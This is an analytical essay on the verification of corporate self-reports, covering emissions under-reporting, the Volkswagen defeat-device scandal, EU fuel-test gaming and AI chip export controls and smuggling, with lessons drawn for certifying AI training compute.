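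This study used no independent instrument. The researchers could count only the errors that companies chose to correct, so the true error rate may be higher than 58%.

The upward tilt could come from honest mistakes, which don't always cancel out in a sum of many parts. Careless companies will tend to report too little, because it is easier to forget a subsidiary or a leaking valve than to add one that doesn't exist. The same applies to a developer adding up the stages of a training run. A pattern of low totals is therefore weaker evidence of lying than a pattern of low readings from a single chimney would be.

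A company can manipulate its emissions record by revising past figures upward. Under the main international standard, a company that buys another firm should add that firm's emissions to its own past figures, and one that sells a division should subtract them, so that the trend stays comparable. *Do Firms Manipulate Their Carbon Emissions Reporting?* (Gipper, Sampson and Shi, 2026) found that the same company was more likely to restate its past emissions in years when it merged than in years when it sold part of its business. Raising past figures after a merger and leaving them unchanged after a sale both make current emissions look better by comparison.

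Their main test compared companies' reporting before and after a controversy over their emissions. They followed 896 listed companies from 2012 to 2021 and identified 480 severe, widely publicised controversies, each over a particular company's emissions. For each company and year, they estimated the emissions that its production should have caused and compared this with what it reported. They found little sign of under-reporting before a controversy, but in the four years afterwards, companies reported significantly less than the estimate.

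The benchmark is a model, so a company that cut its emissions after a scandal in a way the model missed would wrongly appear to have underreported. Gipper and colleagues have a fairly good answer to this. The shortfall was concentrated among companies that had not sold dirty assets, invested in cleaner technology or developed green patents. Scandals over social issues or other kinds of pollution had no similar effect, and the shortfall was largest where companies relied more on estimates than on direct measurement. A poor estimation method would produce errors before a scandal as well as after it. These results are the strongest evidence of intent in the carbon studies, but they describe companies on average and could not prove intent at any one company.

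*Emissions dissonance* (Lepere, Maso and colleagues, 2025) compared 279 companies' emissions reports for 2022 with estimates from Climate TRACE, a non-profit project that draws on more than 300 satellites and thousands of other sensors. The paper added up Climate TRACE's estimates for individual sites to get a total for each owner. Seventy-five companies, or 27%, had reported at least 20% less than these totals. Of these, 33 were American energy companies.

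The rest of the sample makes this result harder to interpret. Another 175 companies had reported at least 20% *more* than Climate TRACE found, and only 29 were within 20% of it. Lepere and colleagues reasonably attribute the 175 to gaps in Climate TRACE, which doesn't cover everything a large company does. Such gaps would make under-reporting harder to detect, which counts in favour of their finding. But other errors could make accurate reports look too low. For oil and gas, the "observed" emissions come partly from engineering models of fields and refineries, so the researchers were partly comparing one estimate with another.

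Another problem is that the researchers divided each site's emissions among its owners by share, while many companies count all the emissions from sites they operate and none from sites that a partner operates. A company that owns 40% of a gas field run by someone else could follow its accounting rules exactly and still appear to be hiding emissions. Lepere and colleagues do not claim that the under-reporting was deliberate.

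The evidence is mixed on whether assurance helps. Gipper and colleagues found that companies bought more of it after a scandal, but that under-reporting continued unless the board also oversaw climate matters. Of the 75 companies in the Climate TRACE comparison, 35 had disclosed that someone audited their sustainability reports. However, *Emissions restatements after the SEC's request for public input on climate-related disclosures* (Aobdia, Köchling and colleagues, 2025) found that companies with assured data made smaller upward corrections after the American securities regulator made this request. Their original figures may have been better, or they may have been less willing to reopen figures that someone had already approved. The mixed results are not surprising, because companies choose and pay for this assurance much as Gujarat's plants did for their audits.

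### Methane that belongs to no one in particular

Oil and gas operators have often used average leak rates to estimate how much methane escapes from wells, pipes and tanks. In 2024 the Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group, launched an $88 million satellite called MethaneSAT to measure these leaks directly. The group lost contact with it a year later, but published a first worldwide analysis on 2 February 2026. According to Inside Climate News' *MethaneSAT Releases First Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Climate Pollution*, the analysis covers 45 regions that produce half of the world's onshore oil and gas, using measurements taken between May 2024 and June 2025.

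MethaneSAT found methane emissions 50% higher overall than in two widely used inventories, the EPA's and an international database called EDGAR, as Gizmodo reported. It found three times the inventories' emissions in basins where gas made up at least a fifth of the energy produced, but 30% less than the inventories in basins that produced mostly oil.

Oil & Gas Watch's *Data from satellite tracking methane releases* (2026) described this as operations "underreporting methane emissions in official inventories". But officials or researchers compile these inventories as estimates for a country or region. No company certified the total, so the gap cannot show that a company lied. Wrong average leak rates would explain the gap, and would also explain why the inventories were too high for oil basins. An investigator would need other evidence to show deceit, such as a company's own measurements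 that contradicted the figure it filed.

A satellite that measures a whole basin usually can't attribute emissions to a particular company. According to MethaneSAT, 70% of the methane from onshore oil and gas in the continental United States comes from small, scattered sources that each release less than 100 kilograms an hour, and neighbouring sites may belong to different companies. Other instruments can pinpoint large plumes. UCLA Law's *Spotlight on the Top 10 Largest Persistent Methane Plumes in 2025* lists ten American oil and gas sites where two such instruments detected plumes at least three times. Even at these sites, a few overpasses don't show how much methane the site released over the year or whether its operator knew about the leak.

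### When the firm runs the meter

Automatic recording doesn't guarantee an accurate report. China's power plants and Berkshire both had automatic monitors. A dishonest firm can still tamper with the monitor, lose its data or run equipment that nobody is monitoring. The American rules deal with lost data well. Tampering is harder to deal with, because the plant's own daily tests are mainly good at catching faults, and a manager who wants a low reading can arrange for the monitor to pass.

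An outside check works better if the firm can't prepare for it. Berkshire's managers could evade audits as long as they knew when the auditors were coming, and Volkswagen programmed its cars to recognise when they were being tested. Surprise visits would not be expensive. The EPA's field audits cost between about $7,500 and $11,500 each, so the $7.25 million that Berkshire's owner and operator paid would have covered at least 600 audits, enough for about half the facilities in the programme.

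Satellites cannot replace these visits. Only 16% of the power plants in the Chinese data stood far enough from others for a fair comparison, and the result was an average across a group of plants over many months. A regulator could use that average to see that a region's figures look wrong, but not to prove a case against one plant.

The contrast within China is the most informative evidence for a compute cap. Plants in the two kinds of region had the same type of monitor and worked under the same national rules on falsification. Satellite data broadly matched the plants' reports where the new limit was fairly easy to meet, but not where it was four times stricter. The sample is small, but it suggests that firms that report accurately under an easy rule, such as today's compute thresholds, may not do so under a hard one.

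## Volkswagen: the penalty for a false certificate

Like the Chinese power plants whose readings were least believable, Volkswagen faced a limit that was hard to meet. In 2006, its engineers began designing a diesel engine for stricter American rules on nitrogen oxides. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they realised that they could not build one that both met the new standard and attracted enough buyers, so they wrote software to cheat the test. Volkswagen has since paid more than $20 billion in the United States alone, which makes its case useful for studying what a very large F can and can't do.

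### What Volkswagen certified

A carmaker needs a certificate of conformity from the EPA to sell a new model in the United States. To get one, it tests a car on a dynamometer (a treadmill for cars) and sends the agency the results, along with a description of any software that alters the emission controls. During the test, the car follows a drive cycle, a fixed series of speeds and accelerations that the agency publishes in advance. The EPA repeats some of the tests. European carmakers paid outside laboratories to run a similar test.

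Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests by recognising the published drive cycle. During a test, it ran the emission controls fully and the car passed. On the road, it cut them back, and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen did not disclose this software in its applications for certificates. It also told American customs officials that each imported car obeyed environmental law.

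The test results could be accurate, because the cars did meet the emissions limit on the dynamometer. Volkswagen falsely claimed that they performed the same way on the road. A back-check that repeated the standard test would have confirmed the original reading.

EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* counts about 590,000 affected cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. In the last of their cases, German prosecutors said more than nine million vehicles were affected, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen*. The cheating went on for about seven years before authorities exposed it.

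Several people inside the company had chances to stop it. Around 2012 parts began to fail in some cars, and engineers suspected the cars were spending too much time in test mode, which strained the exhaust system. According to the American charging documents, they explained the software to two managers, who encouraged them to keep hiding it. In 2014 the engineers improved the software, partly by having it check the angle of the steering wheel, and installed the new version in cars that customers already owned. Volkswagen told regulators and customers that the update would improve durability and emissions.

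### How it came out

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions on the road with portable equipment. The university published its results in March 2014. Some Volkswagens emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than on the dynamometer, but the measurements couldn't show why.

Regulators took another 18 months to find out. California's air regulator, working with the EPA, tested the cars itself and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. Employees replied with data and presentations that blamed innocent mechanical problems. So an on-road reading could raise p a lot without bringing it to 1, because p also depends on proving that the declaration was false.

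Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesels without an explanation. The EPA withheld the certificate, which halted sales of those cars (Congressional Research Service, 2016). This power was useful because the agency could stop future sales without first proving fraud over past ones. Similarly, an authority that had to approve each large training run could refuse the next run until the developer had explained the last.

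Volkswagen's first confession was incomplete. In November 2015 the EPA accused it of using similar software in its larger diesel engines since model year 2014. Volkswagen then told the agency that the software had been in all the diesels of that size it had sold in the United States since 2009.

### What it cost the company and its managers

In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to two settlements, one of $14.7 billion over its 2.0-litre cars and one of $1 billion over its 3.0-litre cars. In January 2017 it accepted a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements. These add up to $20 billion, or about $34,000 for each American car. Only the $4.3 billion from 2017, about $7,300 per car, was mainly punishment. The earlier settlements dealt with the cars on the road and the environmental harm they had caused. EHN's *Volkswagen executives convicted in emissions fraud as fallout from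 diesel scandal continues*, a summary of a *New York Times* report, puts the size of the scandal at $30 billion.

Individual managers have received much lighter penalties than the company, and much later. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud after a trial of almost four years. Jens Hadler, who had led diesel-engine development, received four and a half years in prison, and Hanno Jelden, another senior engineer, received two years and seven months, according to Claims Journal (2025). The other two received suspended sentences. The verdicts are under appeal.

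Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive when the scandal broke, denied any criminal responsibility. The court has provisionally halted his trial because of his health, according to the Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselskandal* (2026). A fourth trial, due to begin in November 2026, originally had eleven accused, but prosecutors dropped the case against eight in return for payments. One of the eight, a former head of Volkswagen's American business, reportedly paid €48,500. The fifth and last big trial opened on 24 November 2026 against six people, with hearings scheduled until December 2028, 22 years after the engineers began work on the engine.

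As of May 2025, Rupert Stadler, who ran Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, was the highest-ranking former executive convicted in the affair. He admitted to fraud by negligence in 2023 and received a fine and a suspended sentence, Fortune (2025) reported. Tageblatt's *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef* (2026) reports that he was to pay Volkswagen €4.1 million in a separate settlement, although the damage attributed to him was about €300 million. The payment would cover about 1.4% of that damage. In October 2026 an appeal court ruled the shareholders' approval of the settlement invalid, so the settlement may not stand.

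The simple model of deterrence treats a firm as one person who weighs pF against G. At Volkswagen, shareholders paid most of F, while engineers and managers decided whether to cheat. A manager who expects to lose their job for missing a target, and to be punished lightly if the fraud is discovered a decade later, may choose fraud even when pF is far larger than G for the company.

### Whether it deterred anyone else

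Four other manufacturers later settled large American cases over diesel emissions. Fiat Chrysler's American subsidiary and Hino, a truck maker owned by Toyota, pleaded guilty. Daimler and Cummins, an engine maker, settled without admitting wrongdoing.

| Company | What the case covered | Model years | Main American settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiat Chrysler | About 100,000 Jeeps and Ram pickups | 2014–2016 | About $800 million (2019) and $300 million (2022) |
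| Daimler | About 250,000 Mercedes-Benz cars and vans | 2009–2016 | $1.5 billion (2020) |
| Cummins | About 630,000 Ram pickup engines with alleged defeat devices | 2013–2019 | Over $2 billion (2024) |
| Hino | Over 105,000 truck and other engines | 2010–2022 | Over $1.6 billion (2025) |

A defeat device is hardware or software that weakens emission controls outside the test. Hino's engineers used a cruder method, altering test results and sometimes inventing figures for tests they had never run, much as Gujarat's auditors did.

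The conduct in all four cases began before Volkswagen's exposure in September 2015, so none of these companies could have considered that penalty when they started. The affected Fiat Chrysler and Daimler vehicles end with model year 2016. Cummins's alleged defeat devices continued until model year 2019, and Hino filed false applications until the same year. The Cummins settlement also covered about 330,000 engines from model years 2019 to 2023 with software that Cummins allegedly failed to disclose. At least part of that conduct therefore started after the industry knew what Volkswagen had paid.

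This is a poor record for deterrence, but it isn't a fair test of whether the penalty discouraged *new* frauds. A company that was already cheating in 2015 would still have been liable for the engines it had sold if it quietly stopped, and a sudden change in its test results might have attracted attention. The large reduction in the penalty that Kaplow and Shavell recommend for confessing is meant for companies in that position. There is also no record of managers who considered cheating after 2015 and decided against it, or of companies that still haven't been caught.

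The chance of being caught rose at almost the same time as the expected fine, so their effects are hard to separate. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for defeat devices. Its expanded testing exposed Fiat Chrysler. Volkswagen also had to agree to road-test its own cars with the same type of portable equipment that had been used to catch it.

A huge fine may not have been enough on its own to deter Volkswagen. Suppose its managers had foreseen the full $30 billion but put the chance of discovery at 1%. The expected cost would have been $300 million, or about $33 for each of nine million vehicles. If a compliant emissions system added more than $33 to the cost of a car, cheating would have looked profitable. At a 50% chance of discovery, the expected cost would have been almost $1,700 per vehicle.

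Volkswagen's managers had no reason to expect the deception to cost $30 billion. In 1998, seven truck-engine makers, including Cummins, had settled an American case over defeat devices for about $1 billion in total. Nobody knows how likely the managers thought they were to be caught, but they had some grounds for optimism, because the regulators used a test that the software could detect and the cars had passed it for years.

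### Gaming the test within the rules

Carmakers also found legal ways to do well on the European test. In 2007 the EU announced its first binding limit on cars' carbon dioxide emissions, which depend directly on fuel use, and it began enforcing the limit in 2012. If carmakers had left their cars unchanged, they would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per vehicle.

Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared cars' official fuel use with the fuel their drivers bought. Their data came from a Dutch fuel-card company and covered more than 250,000 drivers over twelve years. Each time a driver filled up, the company recorded the litres and the driver typed in the car's mileage. The gap between road and laboratory fuel use was small and fairly stable for cars built before 2007, but averaged more than 50% for 2014 models. Reynaert and Sallee conclude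 that about 65% of the improvement measured in laboratories since the policy began was false.

Most of the drivers had company cars and didn't pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven less economically than other people. That could make the gap larger in every year, but it would not easily explain why the gap started to grow when the rules changed. The growth was also similar for all carmakers.

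The test rules gave carmakers many ways to do this. They did not expressly forbid modifying the test car, so testers could remove its side mirrors, tape over seams in the bodywork and overinflate the tyres. Reynaert and Sallee mention that a carmaker could also tune an engine to run efficiently at the exact speeds in the test. That is close to what Volkswagen did, except that its software switched off pollution controls in a way that the law prohibited.

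Their simulations suggest that competition increased the temptation to game the rules. A strict rule roughly tripled what a single carmaker gained by gaming while its rivals stayed honest. Car buyers also gained, because the savings lowered prices by more than the misleading labels cost them. The harm was to the environment, and customers had little reason to complain. AI customers might be equally content with a developer that got around a compute cap.

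The gap between official and on-road emissions persisted after 2014. Official emissions from new combustion and hybrid cars fell by 19.5% between 2009 and 2022, but their on-road emissions fell by only 5.8% (ICCT, 2024).

The EU introduced a more realistic test in 2017, and new cars registered since 2021 must carry a meter that records their fuel use. National authorities must also check official values by testing cars already in use, according to the European Commission. In the first meter data, for cars registered in 2021, petrol cars emitted 23.7% more carbon dioxide than their official figures and diesels 18.1% more, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*. These gaps are smaller than under the old test. They don't measure cheating, since cold weather, heavy loads and fast driving all use extra fuel.

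Auto Express reported that plug-in hybrids were much further off, emitting about three and a half times their official figure. The official calculation assumes that drivers cover a certain share of their distance on electricity, and the EU has decided to revise that assumption. A carmaker could follow this formula honestly and still report a number far from the car's actual emissions.

The first meter results came from 600,000 vehicles. ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2026) used data from about eight million cars, and the European Environment Agency (2026) published another year's readings in September. Regulators can now check every year whether the gap between official and real-world CO2 values is growing, without waiting for a university to test cars. Reynaert has also called for realistic, randomised tests enforced by third parties, according to Lubes'n'Greases. If carmakers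 couldn't predict the test, legal tuning and illegal software would both be less useful to them.

### An on-road test for a finished training run

Volkswagen's cars kept emitting nitrogen oxides after the company had certified them, so an outsider could measure their emissions on the road. A training run, however, is already over when the developer signs the declaration. Running the finished model doesn't repeat the computation that produced it, and the model's abilities give only a rough idea of how much compute went into training.

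An authority could instead measure the training run while it is happening, or rely on records that outsiders keep for their own purposes. The Dutch fuel-card company collected its data to bill customers and had no interest in making any carmaker look good. Electricity suppliers and cloud-computing companies keep similar billing records. These could show that a data centre had done much more computing than its owner declared, but not what the computing was for. A developer could say that the chips had been used to answer customers' questions. The authority would then have a discrepancy and an innocent explanation for it, roughly as California's regulator did in 2014.

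To test that explanation, an examiner would need the developer's logs and the copies of the model saved during training. The examiner could pick a stretch of the training run at random, repeat it and see whether the result matched the next saved copy. The developer should have to hand over a fixed set of records before learning which stretch the examiner will repeat. Otherwise it could prepare for the check, as Volkswagen prepared for the drive cycle. The check would not reveal a training run that the developer had not declared.

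Volkswagen also pleaded guilty to obstructing justice by destroying documents. Destroying them did little to hide the cheating, because hundreds of thousands of cars on American roads still contained the software. An AI developer, by contrast, could destroy most of the evidence by deleting its training logs and model checkpoints. A rule for certifying compute would therefore have to require developers to keep these records, with penalties as severe for a missing record as for a false one.

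## Export controls: buyers' promises about AI chips

The United States restricts sales of its most powerful AI chips to China. To stop the chips from arriving through other countries, it relies largely on exporters' declarations and their customers' promises. Exporters have to vouch for what foreign customers will do with the chips after delivery, which they can't see, whereas Volkswagen certified cars it had built itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, checks a small share of shipments afterwards.

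### One shipment of servers

Suppose an American manufacturer sells 100 servers, each containing eight advanced chips, to a cloud-computing company in Malaysia. The manufacturer classifies the servers by comparing the chips' performance with the limits in the export regulations, to determine whether it needs a licence to send them there. It screens the buyer against government lists of restricted parties, such as the Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods. It also obtains an end-use statement, in which the buyer promises in writing who will use the servers, where and for what. Before shipping, it files an electronic record naming the goods, the recipient and the destination. If the sale needs a licence, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and other agencies review the application. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62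 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

An exporter can misclassify a chip by mistake, and a chip designer can legally design one to stay within the limits. After the United States restricted advanced chips in October 2022, Chinese companies could still import Nvidia's A800 and H800, which complied with the rules. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that such chips were only 10 to 30% less powerful than the versions sold elsewhere. BIS banned the A800 and H800 in October 2023. Nvidia then developed another compliant chip, the H20, which BIS restricted in April 2025.

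Screening can miss a restricted company that buys through a subsidiary. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one. In November, after industry objected, it suspended the rule for one year, according to JD Supra's *Export Controls & Sanctions*.

A buyer can lie in the end-use statement. If the manufacturer believes the lie, it files an untrue export record without being guilty of false certification. CNAS argues that the law gives exporters little reason to check buyers more closely. A company commits a crime only if it breaks the rules wilfully, so one that asks few questions is safer from prosecution than one that investigates and ignores what it finds. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew of the breach, but it is reportedly reluctant to do so. Dent wrote in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*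 (October 2026) that American officials had reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's own checks on customers.

### How many buyers get a visit

After a sale, BIS specialists search shipping records for risky transactions and ask an export control officer to visit the buyer. The officer looks for the goods, and BIS then rates the check. A "favourable" rating means the buyer is using the goods as the rules require. An "unfavourable" rating means there are signs of a breach, such as goods that have gone to someone else. BIS rates a check "unverified" when the officer could not finish it, for instance because the buyer refused access or could not be found.

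In fiscal year 2025, BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, all but 54 of them after shipment. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) compares the number of post-shipment checks BIS approved for China and Hong Kong with all American exports there.

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Checks | Exports per check |
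|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 |

The export figures include ordinary goods that need no licence, so BIS probably checks a larger share of advanced chips, but the audit gives no separate figure for them.

BIS never carried out 23 of these 642 checks. It left another 76 open past its own deadlines, half of them for more than a year. In 13 cases, staff did not add Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results to the watch list BIS uses to screen later licence applications. Managers learned of these problems only from the auditors. BIS objected to the overall finding that it had not taken adequate action, saying the checks are only one part of its enforcement work, but it accepted the recommendations.

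CNAS reports that Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments also make BIS less free to investigate inside China. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), a 2023 House committee report found that BIS approved most requests to transfer sensitive technology to Chinese companies, even though the companies were likely to break their promises not to share it with the defence sector. BIS has since become stricter. It says it granted 16 new licences for companies on the Entity List in the last three quarters of 2025, compared with more than 2,100 under the Biden administration.

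The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has few people for this work. Tom's Hardware, citing a Senate report, put the number of export control officers at 11 worldwide. CNAS counted six for East, South and Southeast Asia. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, while its funded posts rose from 403 to 585. It also found that BIS had no long-term staffing plan. BIS says it is hiring many more enforcement staff in 2026.

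Another GAO review found that BIS had removed licence conditions without consulting the agencies that help review licences. BIS said those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms. If BIS removes a condition that matters, an officer who later visits the buyer has one fewer promise to check.

### What the checks found

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) covers 676 checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023, mainly on goods at risk of reaching Russia or Belarus. The bureau rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. If the favourable ratings were right, between 6% and 20% of the checks involved a breach, depending on how many of the unverified buyers were hiding one.

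BIS chose these shipments because they looked risky, so the false-compliance rate for all American exports is probably lower than these percentages. The percentages aren't a very good measure for risky exports either, because the specialists had no common method of choosing shipments. Most of the specialists the auditors interviewed did not know or use the official targeting guidelines. One searched transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back five years.

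The favourable ratings may also be too generous. BIS notifies the foreign government, the company or both before a visit, which gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare, as Berkshire's managers prepared for their yearly audits. The auditors also found that 111 of the 157 checks they examined lacked supporting records in the main database, and staff could find no documents at all for seven.

The State Department runs its own checks on arms exports. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, more than a third of the cases it closed in fiscal year 2024 were unfavourable, as were less than a third in fiscal year 2025. These figures don't show that arms buyers lie more often than chip buyers, because the agencies may differ in how they choose targets and rate results.

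BIS could estimate how often buyers break their promises, without making extra visits, by checking a random sample of advanced chip shipments. If it checked 1,786, about as many shipments as it now checks worldwide after they are sent, and 5% of the buyers had broken their promises, it could estimate that rate to within about one percentage point, assuming that officers always recognise a breach. But BIS would then make fewer visits to the buyers it suspects most.

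A 2025 law requires BIS to report to Congress every year on its end-use checks and licence decisions for listed companies, according to Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025).

### How many chips reached China

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said the company had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Estimates of how many chips are smuggled vary widely.

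CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It considered both small purchases from resellers and larger purchases by cloud companies that serve as fronts. It broke each route into factors, such as the number of sellers and the number of chips each sold in a year, and used press reports to assign each factor a range. A computer then drew values from those ranges many times and calculated a total for each draw.

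The ranges are wide because the evidence is poor. The researchers found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on Chinese websites, which implied a stock equal to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Some of the advertisements were probably fake, and the largest sales probably never appear on such sites. If the central estimate is right, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the AI training compute that China acquired in 2024, but the figure could be from 1% to 40%.

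Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. To compare different models, it counts a chip twice as fast as an H100 as two. For 2024 alone, it estimates 169,000 chips, close to CNAS's figure. Their agreement is weaker evidence because Epoch based part of its model on CNAS's method.

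Epoch also added up the alleged cases, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of that total, and Epoch is uncertain how many chips reached China in each. One is a prosecution over servers made by Super Micro. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips, though Megaspeed had blocked some inspections, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Justice Department is investigating.

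Epoch estimated total smuggling from known cases by guessing what share of smuggling becomes known. Its central guess was 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its results therefore aren't independent evidence of how often authorities catch false declarations.

Epoch's central estimate equals about 3% of the world's AI computing power. Much of that computing power never left the United States and needed no end-use statement. No one has measured what share of exported computing power ended up in China against the rules, but it must be higher than 3%, and higher still among sales to little-known resellers.

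### Three prosecutions

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to export $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia that posed as the real customers. One of them, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded Super Micro and was an executive and board member. According to Epoch, the indictment specifically alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. All three face up to 20 years in prison if convicted.

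Prosecutors also allege that the company ordering most of these servers had no room to store or use so many. A supplier can test an end-use statement before shipping by asking where the servers will go and whether the building has enough electricity. But this check depends on the supplier's staff wanting to know the answer, and in this case prosecutors accuse one of the supplier's own executives.

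The second case began on 1 October 2026, when agents arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles. A three-count indictment accuses the owner of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China (Justice Department, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Prosecutors say the servers travelled through Malaysia and Singapore on false paperwork (Uko, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, 2026).

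The case against a company called Hao Global has gone further than the other two and produced a plea deal. According to Epoch, the deal indicates that the 1,776 H100 chips in the case reached China. This case is much smaller than the others, so the best-proven cases account for little of the estimated total.

Prosecutors have brought at least four such cases since November 2025, over chips and servers worth about $974 million, according to *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026). They have charged eleven people, two of whom have pleaded guilty. American suppliers sold the hardware legally, relying on paperwork that named a buyer who never took delivery. One named buyer was Janford Realtor, a Tampa property firm, and a careful supplier might have asked why it was ordering AI chips.

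Convictions come years after the conduct. BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case. It had closed seven of the 290 Russia and Belarus cases it opened in the period the Inspector General reviewed.

### What a broken promise costs

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The maximum civil penalty per violation is the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. In February 2026, BIS announced the maximum penalty, $252 million, against Applied Materials, a maker of chip-factory equipment, for exports to a company on the Entity List. A penalty of twice the transaction value implies exports worth about $126 million.

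Cadence Design Systems, which sells software and hardware for designing chips, settled with BIS for $95 million in July 2025. It had exported its products to listed organisations in China that BIS links to the country's nuclear weapons programme. Cadence also agreed to plead guilty in a parallel criminal case, which brought the total for both cases to about $140 million after credits. The BIS settlement made up most of the $108 million in civil penalties that BIS imposed in 2025, up from $10 million in 2024. One large case can change the yearly total this much, so the rise is weak evidence that BIS is catching more violators.

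The maximum fine grows with the size of the deal, so it deters large smugglers better than a fixed fine would, but it may still be too small. Epoch lists a broker who reportedly bought chips for about $50 million and resold them for $103 million. Ignoring other costs, the broker gained $53 million, and a fine of twice the purchase price would be $100 million, so the fine alone would deter this deal only if the chance of detection were above 53%. A 14% chance would have been enough to deter another broker, who reportedly bought chips for $180 million and resold them for $230 million. Epoch guesses that the chance is 25%, which would make the fine large enough to deter the second deal but not the first.

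Prison raises the expected penalty only for people whom the United States can arrest. Selling restricted chips is legal within China. A foreign buyer risks little by signing a false end-use statement if they never plan to visit or trade with the United States again.

BIS's penalty guidelines roughly halve the starting point for a civil fine if a company reports its own violation before the government learns of it. By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, a risk-neutral company would confess in return for a halved fine only if it thinks its chance of being caught is at least 50%. The true discount may be larger, because a company that comes forward is also more likely to avoid criminal charges. Since 2024, BIS has also treated a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as grounds for a heavier penalty. Both rules mainly influence established exporters, who have a business to protect.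 A front company with no other customers has little reason to confess and may have no money for a fine.

### Checking where the chips are

CNAS proposed that chip designers add software to let an owner prove that a chip isn't in China. One way is to measure how quickly the chip answers a signal from a trusted computer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It can't be in Shanghai, which is more than twice as far. A slow answer doesn't show that the chip is far away, since an ordinary network delay could also cause it.

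The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require a system for verifying where exported AI chips are. It is not yet law. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed including a group of chip bills in the annual defence bill. His was the last approval they needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure has a good chance of becoming law.

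The bill might not result in chips sending signals. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be periodic inspections at the buyer's site. Company attestations are another option, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If the department chose attestations, it would be relying on another declaration to check the buyer's promise.

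In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random. The objection is sound because a buyer who knows the inspection date can make sure the right servers are in the building.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, says that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation. According to Faisal, Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its processors for American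 government audits. This makes the claim of infeasibility harder to believe, at least for inventory tracking.

The US Commerce Department also said it would require licences for shipments of advanced chips to five countries, with an exception for some US-based companies, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

Location is only one of the three things an end-use statement covers. A chip can stay in Malaysia while a company in China uses it over the internet, which Epoch says current rules generally permit. Knowing where chips are would help an authority enforcing a compute cap look for undeclared training runs, but neither a location signal nor an electricity bill can show what the chips are doing.

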